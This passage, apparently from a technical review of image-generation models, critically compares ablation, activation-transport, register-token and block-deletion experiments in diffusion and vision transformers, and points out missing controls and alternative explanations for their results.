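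*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the first group, repeats the finding that the size of these activations depends mainly on the timestep. It also repeats the single-block test and reports the same results for prompt match, so it is not independent support for the claim that content survives. It covers more models and introduces a method that suppresses the channels strongly only in the later steps.

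| | Gan and colleagues, 2025 | Turri and colleagues, zeroing | Turri and colleagues, transport | Gan and colleagues, 2026, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | SD3, SD3.5, FLUX.1 | FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image, SANA1.5 | The same five | SD3, SD3.5, FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and others |
| Channels | One or two fixed channels | The $k$ with the largest average value, chosen anew for each picture and layer | The 1,024 largest (512 in SANA1.5) | Those far above the median size, fixed in advance |
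| Substitute | Zero | Zero | Values from another prompt's run | The original value times a factor between 0 and 1 |
| Layers | One block | All | The middle third | One block |
| Steps | All, as far as the description shows | All | All | All, but almost no change in the early ones |
| Measure | Prompt match, preference and aesthetic scores | CLIP-T, ImageReward, aesthetic score, FID | Similarity to both prompts and both original pictures | Preference and aesthetic scores of guided pictures |

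### Lost detail or collapse

The results conflict less than their descriptions do. Both experiments made the pictures worse, so neither supports calling the channels idle, and the disagreement is about what the channels do.

One difference is how much of each channel the ablation removed. Blocks add to the residual stream, so later blocks can restore part of what was zeroed. If each of SD3's 24 blocks added 5 to a channel, the channel would reach 30 after block 6 and 120 at the end. If a researcher zeroed it only after block 6, the remaining 18 blocks would still bring it to 90, whereas zeroing it after every block would keep it from ever rising above 5. The real blocks won't all add the same amount, and the ablation may change what they add, but zeroing a channel after every block is a much more severe ablation than zeroing it once.

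The number of channels also differs. Gan and colleagues zeroed one channel in SD3 and two of the 3,072 in FLUX.1. Turri and colleagues called the $k$ highest-ranked channels "massive activations" and increased $k$ step by step. For transport they moved 1,024 channels, a third of those in FLUX.1. Most of these can't be among a handful of extreme outliers, so the two groups use the same term for very different sets of channels.

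#### How strong is the evidence for "detail only"?

In 2025, Gan and colleagues compared each disrupted picture with the original. The disrupted picture scored higher in 51.2% of comparisons on CLIPScore, a version of CLIP-T, and in 46.2% on BLIPScore, a similar measure based on another network. It scored higher in only 2.8% of comparisons on HPSv2.1, a preference score, and in 7.8% on an aesthetic score.

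These numbers show that the match to the prompt held up much better than the general quality, but not that the damage was limited to detail. Any visible fault can lower a preference score, so the evidence for lost detail comes from looking at the pictures. A win rate also ignores the size of each difference, so ninety small gains and ten complete failures would look like a success for the disrupted model.

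Their practical application of the finding gives a reason for doubt. At each step they compute the normal prediction $\epsilon$ and a second prediction $\epsilon_{\text{zeroed}}$ with the channel zeroed, then push the result away from the second one:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon + w\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{zeroed}})$$

If zeroing removed only detail, this guidance should add only detail, but it also raised the average BLIPScore from 66.74 to 76.52 in SD3 and from 57.60 to 80.55 in FLUX.1 when used without classifier-free guidance. Perhaps unguided pictures are so poor that sharpening them makes the objects easier to recognise, or perhaps the channel also affects content. When the researchers combined the two kinds of guidance, BLIPScore fell slightly in both models, which fits their account better.

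#### What a collapse can show

Turri and colleagues generated five pictures for each of 1,000 object classes and compared their scores with those of the untouched model. Zeroing the largest channels lowered CLIP-T and ImageReward by similar amounts whether the channels belonged to text tokens or image tokens. Zeroing the image-token channels worsened FID and the aesthetic score more, and produced more unnatural artefacts.

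They infer that text and image tokens both carry information needed to match the prompt. This is plausible for the text tokens, because the pictures stayed comparatively intact while the match to the prompt got worse. The inference is weak for the image tokens, because a picture that has broken down matches no prompt. CLIP-T would therefore fall even if the zeroed channels contained only a constant needed for normalisation.

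FLUX.1 is the natural model for resolving the disagreement, because both groups studied it. One experiment would zero channels 154 and 1446, which Gan and colleagues identified, first in one block and then in all of them. This would show whether the number of blocks determines whether the output loses detail or collapses. A second experiment would zero more channels in a single block to show the effect of the number of channels. Neither group has reported this combination of experiments.

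### Moving channels between prompts

Turri and colleagues also use activation transport. They start two runs from the same noise with different prompts, a source and a target. In the middle layers, at every step, they copy the source's values for the 1,024 channels with the largest activations into the target run, but only at the image positions where the source has its main subject. Across 3,515 pairs of prompts, the resulting pictures usually combined features of both originals.

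Transport is a form of resample ablation that shifts each channel by the difference between its values in the two runs. A channel at 150 in both runs doesn't change, whereas zeroing it shifts it by 150. Transport therefore can't detect a constant bias, for the same reason that mean substitution couldn't in LLaMA2. The collapse may come from a few channels with nearly constant values that the network needs, and the transfer of content from many others whose values depend on the prompt. Turri and colleagues also found that moving fewer channels left the picture closer to its own prompt, which fits this explanation.

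To test whether the large channels are special, they also moved the same number of random channels and the same number of channels with the smallest average values. The table gives CLIP-T between the new picture and the source prompt, where a higher score means more of the source's content carried over. A near-copy of the target picture would score about 38.

| Model | Random channels | Smallest | Largest |
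|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 50.1 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57.0 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 61.1 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 39.7 | 38.2 | 67.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 74.9 |

Turri and colleagues conclude that the largest channels carry the relevant signal, and these channels did transfer the most in every model. But Qwen-Image was the only model in which they transferred much more than the other channels. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, the smallest channels transferred almost as much, so the claim in the paper's title that a few channels draw the whole picture is too strong for at least two of the five models.

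The strong result for the "smallest" channels is less surprising than it sounds, because channels are ranked by the size of their average over all tokens. A channel that is $+5$ on a dog and $-5$ on an equally large background averages zero and ranks last, even though its sign shows exactly where the dog is. If the channel is $-5$ in the other run where it is $+5$ in this one, transport changes its value there by 10, while zeroing changes it by only 5.

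Zeroing the lowest-ranked channels had little effect in the same models. If that holds for as many channels as the transport experiment moved, then a null result from zeroing does not predict the result of patching in FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, just as it did not in Khemais's toy network.

#### Constant in size, different in place

The large channels also reflect the layout of the image. Turri and colleagues split the image tokens into two groups by their values in the 12 largest channels. In the best layer of FLUX.2-klein, the overlap between these groups and a separately computed outline of the main subject was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. With the 12 smallest channels, it stayed near 0.2. Gan and colleagues also published maps in 2026 in which the massive channels follow the structure of the image.

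This is compatible with their finding that the text hardly affects the size of these activations. A channel could have the value 160 on the subject and 140 on an equally large background, whatever the subject is. Its average would then be 150 for every prompt, although the pattern across the picture would differ from prompt to prompt.

Mean substitution could show whether the network uses this pattern. It sets the channel to its average over all prompts and image positions, computed separately for each denoising step because the activations change in size from step to step. If the pictures stayed the same, the channel would be a bias that depends on the timestep. If they lost detail, the variation across the picture would matter. None of the three papers reports this test, even though it answered the same question for LLaMA2.

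### Is it the channel or the size of the change?

All these studies compare large channels with ordinary ones, but the comparison is flawed because zeroing changes a large channel's value more. Suppose one channel has the value 30 and another has the value 0.1, and the output moves by 0.01 for every unit of change in either. Zeroing the first moves the output by 0.3, while zeroing the second moves it by 0.001. A researcher who ignores output changes below 0.01 would call the first channel critical and the second idle, even though the output is equally sensitive to both.

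Zeroing more of the small channels doesn't solve the problem. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so zeroing $n$ channels of size 0.1 gives a change of length $0.1\sqrt n$. Matching a change of length 30 would take 90,000 such channels, but FLUX.1 has only 3,072.

A size-matched control has to add something to the small channels. It could shift 900 of them by 1 each, up or down at random, for a total change of size $\sqrt{900} = 30$. If this left the picture intact but zeroing the large channel did not, the large channel would matter for more than its size. If both did the same damage, the original result would be little evidence about that channel in particular. The normalisation should stay fixed in both runs, because zeroing the large channel shortens the vector and the control lengthens it.

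One can also lower the large channel from 30 to 29.9, which changes it by the same amount as zeroing changes the small channel. Comparing the effects of these two changes shows which channel the output is more sensitive to.

Shifts can also reasonably be matched by standard deviations instead of length, because a shift of 1 may be far outside the normal range of a channel that always stays near 0.1. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zeroing it is a shift of about 18 standard deviations. A typical median-sized activation averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zeroing it is a shift of less than one standard deviation. A matched control would shift this activation by 18 standard deviations, or about 5.4.

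None of the studies ran a control that matched the size of the change. They matched only the number of activations or channels zeroed, much as Wu and Summa's random tokens matched the number of sinks but not their attention. Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size and saw no loss. In 2025, Gan and colleagues zeroed an equal number of random other channels, which left the pictures almost unchanged, and Turri and colleagues zeroed the channels with the smallest averages. These controls show that zeroing a few channels does not necessarily ruin the output.

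#### Indirect evidence on size

The 2026 paper by Gan and colleagues comes closer to such a test. In SD3, their guidance method raised HPSv2.1 from 21.84 to 28.65 when it suppressed the massive channel, but only to 23.42 when it suppressed random channels. Suppressing random channels changes the prediction less, though, so the correction $w(\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{zeroed}})$ is probably smaller too. Raising $w$ for the random channels would be an easy way to give both corrections the same length.

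A large change to an activation is not always harmful. In LLaMA2-7B, mean substitution typically changes the largest activation by about 141, which is 700 times the size of a median activation, but perplexity stays the same. The change is only 5.5% of that activation's value, so it hardly affects the normalisation.

The best evidence that size is not the only thing that matters comes from another part of the network. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that draw a requested class of object, such as "dog". A single vector of 1,152 numbers gives the backbone the class and the timestep. In the REPA model, they set all numbers above or below a threshold to zero at every step. The thresholds limit the length of the removed part of the vector.

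| Numbers set to zero | Length of the removed part | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.17 |
| 448 smallest (below 0.01) | Less than 0.22 | 7.21 |
| 762 smallest (below 0.02) | Less than 0.56 | 9.22 |
| 1,110 smallest (below 0.05) | Less than 1.67 | 56.23 |
| 2 largest (above 5) | More than 7.07 | 7.85 |
| 8 largest (above 1) | More than 7.48 | 523.76 |

Removing the two largest numbers changed the vector at least four times as much as removing the 1,110 smallest, yet did far less damage. The size of a change therefore doesn't determine its effect, at least for this vector. The size of a number doesn't show how much it matters either. Removing the two largest worsened FID less than removing the 762 smallest, although Pham and colleagues emphasise that the large numbers carry most of the information about the class.

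The jump from 7.85 to 523.76 may mean that the six numbers between 1 and 5 are the important ones, or that the two largest matter only when those six are missing. The sample pictures look much worse when only the four to six largest numbers are missing, but those sets also include the two largest. Removing only the six would distinguish between the two explanations.

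## Register tokens: removing a part after training against training without it

The work on massive activations included one experiment that zeroed them in the trained LLaMA2-7B and another that trained a small GPT-2 that never developed them. Machine-learning papers call both kinds of experiment an ablation. Removing a part from a trained network tests whether its current weights rely on that part. Training a new network without the part tests whether the developers needed to include it, because the new weights can adapt to its absence.

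Researchers have tried both on register tokens, the extra tokens that carry no image patch, and the two experiments can give very different answers.

### Registers in vision transformers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied networks that turn photographs into features for tasks such as classification. In one of them, DINOv2, about 2% of the patch tokens had roughly ten times the norm (vector length) of the others. These outliers appeared mainly in uniform background areas, and only in the larger models after about a third of the training.

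Darcet and colleagues tested what the outliers contained using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one property from a token's hidden state while the network stays frozen. The probes recovered the position of 41.7% of ordinary patches but 22.8% of outliers. On photographs of aircraft, however, a probe predicted the aircraft model from a single outlier with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

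They then trained new models with a few registers, whose learned starting values are the same for every image. The model processes the registers in every layer and discards their outputs at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the high norms moved to the registers. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method for locating objects without labels improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one test set.

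When DINOv2 was trained without registers, it used background patches as registers. The small gain on ImageNet from training with registers therefore measures the advantage of a dedicated token over a repurposed patch, and doesn't show that DINOv2 has little use for registers.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) distinguished the register token from its function. They identified ten neurons that produce the outliers in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, then overwrote their activations in several ways and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

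| Activations of the ten neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3% |
| Moved to an extra, untrained token | 71.3% |
| Set to zero everywhere | 55.6% |
| Set to zero everywhere, with a fixed attention bias added | 71.3% |

The attention bias adds one key vector and one value vector to each head, both averaged over 1,000 images. OpenCLIP therefore needs the effect of these neurons, but it doesn't need a trained register or an outlier patch to produce it. The neurons also don't need to supply information about the current image, because the bias is the same for every image.

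### Damage from removal is not the value of the part

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, overwrote the registers of trained models after every block. They also tested a DINOv2 model trained without registers, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of ablation. These are the results for the small versions:

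| Model | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without registers | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| Trained with four registers | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, registers set to zero | 48.4% | 61.7% |
| The same, registers set to their mean | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| The same, registers swapped between images | 67.8% | 71.2% |

Zeroing the registers lowers the classification score by 18.9 percentage points, yet the model trained without registers scores 5.9 points higher than the intact model with them. The registers may not be the reason for this 5.9-point gap, because the two models come from separate training runs and Darcet and colleagues found a slight advantage for registers in a larger DINOv2. But the drop from zeroing clearly doesn't show how much a developer would lose by training a model without registers.

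Substituting the mean, swapped registers, or random noise with the same mean and variance did almost no harm. The network therefore relies on having something like a register in those positions, much as LLaMA2 relies on a massive activation whose exact value hardly matters. None of these substitutes blocks attention to the registers, so the experiment doesn't show how the trained model would perform without any register tokens.

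Parodi and colleagues also found that a probe could predict the class of the image from individual registers. After the swap, the registers contained information about the wrong image, but accuracy stayed the same. A successful probe shows that a token contains the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

### Training diffusion transformers with registers

Most of the image generators discussed so far denoise a compressed array, but pixel-space models denoise the picture itself. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) trained pixel-space models, which they call pDiTs, to generate images of the ImageNet classes.

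Without registers, the patch tokens of a pDiT all have similar norms. Since there are no outliers to remove, the original reason for adding registers is absent. Starodubcev and colleagues added them anyway, and FID improved at every model size. (Here FID compares generated pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

| pDiT | 200 epochs, without | 200 epochs, with | 600 epochs, without | 600 epochs, with |
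|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.39 | 5.30 | 4.80 | 3.80 |
| Large | 4.13 | 3.17 | 2.80 | 2.47 |
| Huge | 3.52 | 2.69 | 2.35 | 2.02 |

The gap narrows with training, from 2.09 to 1.00 for the base model. After 600 epochs, the base model without registers is better than the one with registers was after 200. Registers may therefore help partly by speeding up learning. It is not known whether longer training would close the gap completely.

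Although the patches had no outliers, high norms appeared in the registers once these were added. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that this is related to the training loss. A diffusion transformer must predict the right values at every patch, so it can't use a background patch for storage the way DINOv2 does. The loss doesn't apply to registers. If this is right, a pDiT loses more than DINOv2 does when registers are left out, because it has no good replacement for them. Starodubcev and colleagues also found smoother feature maps in the models with registers, especially when the image was very noisy, but they say they have no comprehensive explanation of why registers help.

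Text-to-image models may already have tokens that can replace registers. Starodubcev and colleagues found high-norm tokens among the text tokens in SD3.5, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. Like registers, text tokens have no loss of their own. This may help explain why the register that Li and colleagues added to FLUX.1 displaced so few of the existing sinks.

#### The result depends on the design

Starodubcev and colleagues also trained the base pDiT backbone on two kinds of compressed input: the output of an ordinary autoencoder and features from DINOv2.

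| What the model denoises | FID without registers | FID with registers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 | 5.30 |
| Autoencoder output | 7.20 | 7.17 |
| DINOv2 features | 9.40 | 10.12 |

Registers helped in a backbone designed for autoencoder output, lowering FID from 10.40 to 9.40. With DINOv2 features, they made results worse in both backbones.

The position of the registers mattered even more. The base pDiT has 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. Starodubcev and colleagues trained versions with registers in different blocks for 120 epochs.

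| Blocks with registers | Number of registers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.1 |
| 4 to 11 | 32 | 6.45 |
| 4 to 9 | 32 | 6.65 |
| 0 to 11 | 32 | 11.9 |
| 0 to 4 | 32 | 12.3 |
| 4 to 11 | 4 | 8.37 |
| 0 to 11 | 4 | 10.4 |

A developer who put 32 registers in every block, following the practice in vision transformers, would have concluded that registers are useless or slightly harmful. But introducing them from block 4 onward cuts FID by more than 40%. A null result from retraining therefore applies only to the design tested, just as a null result from removal applies only to the substitute used.

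Starodubcev and colleagues suspect that the early blocks have not yet formed meaningful features for a register to collect. As evidence, they found that after the fifth block, registers present from block 0 contained less information about the class than registers introduced at block 4.

#### Extra tokens or extra information?

Retraining without a part also removes whatever the part adds besides its intended content, so the comparison needs a control. JiT, an earlier pixel-space model, improved its pictures by adding copies of the class label's embedding as extra tokens. The improvement could come from the additional class information or from the extra tokens themselves. Registers help distinguish these explanations because they add the same number of tokens without the label.

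After 200 epochs, the base model had an FID of 7.39 with no extra tokens, 5.30 with registers and 4.71 with class tokens. Registers therefore gave 78% of the improvement that class tokens gave, and after 600 epochs the share was 92%. Most of the benefit came from having extra tokens, whatever they contained at the start.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, using the largest JiT architecture they tested, and found that registers gave a smaller share of the improvement. FID fell from 30.34 to 23.14 with registers and to 15.51 with class tokens, so the share was about half. Judging by their FIDs, these models were at a much earlier stage of training or had weaker sampling settings, and the value of the class information may depend on that.

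### Registers that reveal nothing about the image

Starodubcev and colleagues probed each register of a pDiT after the fifth block. The probe identified the class with an accuracy of about 0.9 from some registers, about 0.4 from others, and only about 0.02 from those with the highest norms. They conclude that some registers carry information about the whole image, while the highest-norm registers act as "norm sinks" that absorb magnitude from the patch tokens.

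These generators receive the class label as an input, so unless the probe runs without the label, its score of 0.9 doesn't show that the class information in the register came from the image.

The 0.02 means only that the class can hardly be recovered from these registers with a linear probe at one point in the network. The registers could still contain something else, such as the noise level or the overall brightness of the picture. Even a register with no information can affect the picture.

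Suppose a register has a value vector of zero for every image, and the value vectors of the other tokens average to $\bar o$. A background patch gives the register 90% of its attention and a patch on the dog gives it 10%. The head then outputs

$$o_{\text{background}} = 0.1\,\bar o, \qquad o_{\text{dog}} = 0.9\,\bar o$$

Blocking attention to the register changes both outputs to $\bar o$, which removes the difference between background and dog. That difference was in the attention weights, and no probe could have found it in the register because the register never changes.

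The attention bias in OpenCLIP doesn't change from image to image either, yet it restored all the accuracy lost by zeroing the neurons.

Probing and ablation can therefore give conflicting results in either direction. DINOv2's registers contain information about the class, but the rest of the network doesn't rely on them for it. A pDiT may depend on its highest-norm registers even though they contain almost no information about the class.

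Neither Starodubcev and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues removed only the highest-norm registers from a trained generator, so the effect of doing so is unknown. Wu and colleagues did exclude patches with very high norms from the training loss, which made FID slightly worse (6.06 instead of 5.89), but those patches stayed in the network.

The missing experiment would be simple to run on a trained pDiT. One would block attention to the highest-norm registers and compare the damage with that from blocking the same number of registers from which the class can be decoded with the probe. A second run would replace the highest-norm registers with their average at each denoising step. If blocking did damage and averaging did not, these registers would be acting as a constant that the network needs.

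### Removing all the registers from a generator

The evidence about removing the whole set is better. Starodubcev and colleagues report that pretrained JiT models "cannot generate without registers". Their registers are JiT's class tokens, so removing them also removes some class information, though the label also reaches the blocks by another route.

This failure shows how strongly JiT's weights rely on the register tokens, but it greatly exaggerates how much worse a generator has to be without them. A base pDiT trained without any extra tokens reaches an FID of 4.80, compared with 3.71 for the base JiT.

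A small change to the training removes most of this reliance. Starodubcev and colleagues trained JiT while dropping all the registers from a random 3% of batches. The network could then generate with or without registers, and its FID with registers was 3.69, practically the same as before. So whether a trained network fails without a part can depend on whether that part was sometimes missing during training.

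They use this network for a method called Register Guidance. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with registers, $v_{\text{r}}$, and one without, $v_{\text{nr}}$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{nr}} + w\,(v_{\text{r}} - v_{\text{nr}})$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger $w$ strengthens whatever the registers contribute. Register Guidance gave an FID of 3.46, and combining it with classifier-free guidance gave 3.32. In the published examples, the main content stays the same while objects become more coherent and details cleaner. Gan and colleagues used the same principle with a zeroed channel, and their guidance mainly sharpened detail.

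If the registers were idle, $v_{\text{r}}$ and $v_{\text{nr}}$ would be equal and $w$ would make no difference, so the method confirms that the registers affect the prediction. It is weaker evidence about what they contribute, because the network was trained far less without registers, and pushing away from any poorly trained prediction might improve the pictures. Starodubcev and colleagues found that an existing method based on that idea did not help JiT, which makes this explanation less likely.

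Register Guidance made FID much worse (13.13) in a JiT trained without dropping registers. That score comes from guiding away from a prediction the network never learned to make, so it isn't the FID of pictures generated without registers.

### Were registers ever left out after training?

Wu and colleagues seem to describe a part that helps during training and makes no difference afterwards. They trained diffusion transformers with 36 registers, reported better pictures, and wrote that the registers are "removed at inference time". Such a part would illustrate in practice the distinction between Wright's and Cummins's senses of function.

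In a diagram caption, they describe the method more specifically, explaining that during inference they discard the registers' outputs and keep only those of the image tokens. Darcet and colleagues do the same, and Wu and colleagues say they follow this common practice. On this reading, the registers take part in every attention layer from the block where they enter, and only their final values go unused.

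The reported computing costs fit this reading. The network has 256 image tokens, so 36 registers make the sequence about 14% longer.

| Block where the registers enter | Blocks with registers | Extra computation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 0 | – | 5.89 |
| 0 | 28 | 14.6% | 5.54 |
| 8 | 20 | 10.4% | 5.33 |
| 16 | 12 | 6.3% | 5.49 |
| 24 | 4 | 2.1% | 5.68 |

The extra computation is proportional to the number of blocks that process the registers. If generation ran without the registers, it would need no extra computation, and there would be little reason to report that computation beside picture quality. The reported computation could in principle refer to training, so this is not proof. But together with the caption and the failure of JiT without its extra tokens, it makes it very likely that the registers are still used during generation. If so, the study is not evidence that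 a generator can do without its registers after training.

The results also differ from those of Starodubcev and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found outliers among the image tokens in the middle blocks of their generator, and registers lowered FID for every kind of input they tried. With DINOv2 features, FID fell from 4.11 to 3.92, whereas Starodubcev and colleagues saw it rise. Registers from block 0 also gave some benefit.

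The two groups used different models and numbers of registers, and Wu and colleagues count a token as an outlier if its norm is more than twice the median, which is a low threshold. Some of their differences in FID may also be due to chance. With a single register starting at block 8, FID was 6.16, worse than with none, while four registers gave 5.47. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether a change of 0.2 or 0.3 is more than random variation.

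### A part that is used only in training

The experiments by Starodubcev and colleagues do contain a clear case of a part that matters only in training, but it isn't a register. Representation alignment adds a second loss during training, which pulls the generator's hidden states towards those of a vision network such as DINOv2. Generation doesn't use the vision network at all, so deleting it afterwards leaves every pixel the same. Training without it is another matter, as the FIDs for the base pDiT show:

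| Training | 200 epochs | 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither registers nor alignment | 7.39 | 4.80 |
| Registers only | 5.30 | 3.80 |
| Alignment only | 4.78 | 3.56 |
| Both | 4.15 | 3.38 |

Starodubcev and colleagues call registers and alignment complementary, and using both gives the best results. But their benefits also overlap. After 200 epochs, registers lower FID by 2.09 without alignment and by 0.63 with it. After 600 epochs, they lower it by 1.00 without alignment and by 0.18 with it. FID is harder to improve when it is already low, but alignment also reduces the percentage improvement from registers, from 21% to 5% after 600 epochs.

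Retraining can therefore miss a part's value for the same reason a single ablation can. Registers would have clearly improved a model trained without alignment, but a team that already used alignment and trained for 600 epochs might have judged them hardly worth adding.

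## Whole blocks of the backbone, and the denoising steps at which they matter

Developers often remove whole blocks of the backbone to make a generator faster. Kim, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BK-SDM*, deleted the entire middle stage of Stable Diffusion's U-Net and saw little harm to many of the pictures. But Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited activations at the same location in other diffusion models and changed what the pictures showed, for instance by adding a smile to a face. These edits suggest that the middle of the network controls the content, although the deletion suggests that it hardly matters.

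### Deleting the middle of the U-Net

The middle stage works at the lowest resolution. Information can also bypass it through the U-Net's shortcuts, called skip connections.

Kim and colleagues generated pictures for 30,000 COCO captions and computed FID against real photographs. They also reported the Inception Score, which uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the pictured objects are (higher is better). The middle stage holds 11% of the U-Net's parameters.

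| Stable Diffusion version | Middle stage | FID | Inception Score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4 | Present | 13.05 | 36.76 | 0.2958 |
| v1.4 | Deleted, no retraining | 15.60 | 32.33 | – |
| v2.1-base | Present | 13.93 | 35.93 | 0.3075 |
| v2.1-base | Deleted, then retrained | 14.84 | 37.29 | 0.3093 |

They call the effect on v1.4 minor, but the Inception Score fell by 12%. For comparison, their "Base" model, which lacks a third of the U-Net's parameters, has an FID of 15.76 and an Inception Score of 33.79 after retraining. Deleting the middle stage without retraining worsens the scores by about as much. The evidence that the pictures stay good comes mainly from looking at examples, and they don't report LPIPS between seed-matched pairs, which would measure how much each picture changed.

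After retraining, v2.1-base without its middle stage scored slightly better than the original on two measures and slightly worse on FID, so a developer can do without the middle stage there. The result for v1.4 is less clear. Removing the middle stage from the compressed "Base" model gives the "Small" model. In v1.4, this lowered the CLIP score by 7%, from 0.2878 to 0.2677, while in v2.1-base the score rose slightly, from 0.2868 to 0.2901. Perhaps the middle stage of v1.4 becomes more important when other blocks are missing, or perhaps v1.4 relies on it more than v2.1-base does. A CLIP score for v1.4 with only its middle stage removed would help decide between these explanations. In 630 pairs of pictures, human judges preferred the original v1.4 to Small 68% of the time.

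### Editing the same location

Kwon and colleagues took frozen models that generate faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms and added a vector to the activations at the bottleneck, the middle of the U-Net. They found that the same direction produced the same kind of change in different pictures and at different denoising steps.

Their sampler gives such edits extra force. *FLUID* (2025), which uses the method to disguise faces, writes each step as a sum of two parts. Without the optional random noise, it is

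$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(\tilde\epsilon) + D_t(\epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the normal noise prediction and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the prediction with the edited bottleneck. $P_t$ is the clean picture that a prediction implies, and $D_t$ adds back the noise that should remain at the next step. Only $P_t$ uses the edited prediction.

Suppose the edit shifts the predicted noise by $\Delta$, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$. An ordinary sampler would use the edited prediction in both parts, and the shifts would nearly cancel:

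$$-0.72\,\Delta + 0.69\,\Delta \approx -0.03\,\Delta$$

Using it only in $P_t$ leaves the full $-0.72\,\Delta$, about 25 times as much, so some of the control comes from the sampler. But *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that editing also works without this change, though the effect is weaker. It also reports that the bottleneck activations determine most of a picture's high-level content but do not fully specify it.

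Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, brought the content of one picture into another by combining their bottleneck features during generation.

Kwon and colleagues did not edit Stable Diffusion, so their result and the deletion could both have been specific to the networks involved. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) partly addressed this by editing Stable Diffusion v1.4, the version from which the middle stage had been deleted without retraining. Li, Shen and colleagues generated pictures from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman". They then searched for a single vector that helped the frozen model reconstruct those pictures from "a photo of a person" when it was added after the middle block at every step.

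Li and colleagues then generated pictures of people in 36 professions, adding the "female" or the "male" vector with equal probability. For the average profession, this reduced the more common gender's share of the pictures from 84% to just under 59%. The vectors carried over to these new prompts even though they had been learned only from pictures of a "person".

### How a dispensable block can sit at an important site

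Let $h$ be the activations that enter the middle stage and $m$ what its blocks add to them. The later layers, $G$, receive $h + m$. Deleting the stage gives $G(h)$, while adding an editing vector $c$ gives $G(h + m + c)$. The deletion removes only $m$, so the information in $h$ still reaches the later layers.

Suppose $h = (1, 0)$, $m = (0, 1)$ and $c = (-2, 0)$, and the later layers respond only to the sign of the first number in a pair.

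| Condition | What the later layers receive | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $(1, 1)$ | $+1$ |
| Middle stage deleted | $(1, 0)$ | $+1$ |
| Vector added | $(-1, 1)$ | $-1$ |

A suitable vector at this site changes the output because the later layers read the site, but those layers work without what the block adds. Li and colleagues searched for a vector that would have the desired effect, so it isn't representative of what the block normally does. Such a search can succeed at any site that the later layers read.

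It is still unknown whether Stable Diffusion works this way. The obvious test is to delete the middle stage from v1.4 and add the gender vectors at the same place. If the vectors still changed the gender, the control would not depend on the middle stage's own computation. If they didn't, the middle stage would be doing something that the picture scores did not reflect. A harsher ablation would set the whole activation at the site to zero, which removes $h$ as well as $m$ and leaves only the skip connections.

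The evidence that the face generators can do without their middle stage is indirect. Kim and colleagues compressed another face generator in the same way as Small and retrained it successfully. This shows that a network can learn to generate faces without a middle stage, but not that the original network made no use of its middle stage.

### Choosing which blocks to remove

Kim and colleagues also removed each block of v1.4 separately and recorded how much the scores changed. In one experiment, they built a smaller model by removing the blocks whose individual removal had lowered the CLIP score least, then retraining the rest. They compared it with models of about the same size whose blocks they had chosen in other ways.

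| How they chose the blocks to remove | Operations per step | FID after retraining | CLIP score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss of CLIP score when removed alone | 205 billion | 21.86 | 0.2283 |
| Smallest estimated effect on the training error | 305 billion | 16.73 | 0.2749 |
| By hand, from the network's design | 218 billion | 16.83 | 0.2668 |

Of these three models, the worst was the one without the blocks whose removal one at a time had seemed least harmful, though removing the blocks with the smallest weights did far more damage. The second method, which estimates each block's effect from derivatives, did well on quality but saved only 10% of the original's 339 billion operations, because it removed only inner blocks.

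Kim and colleagues attribute the CLIP-based choice's poor result to removing too many attention blocks. Those blocks bring in the prompt, so each may have seemed unnecessary because the others could still supply it. The results across model sizes fit this explanation. When they removed fewer blocks, the CLIP-based choice scored 0.2787 after retraining, close to the 0.2841 for the choice by hand. The gap became large only in the smaller models.

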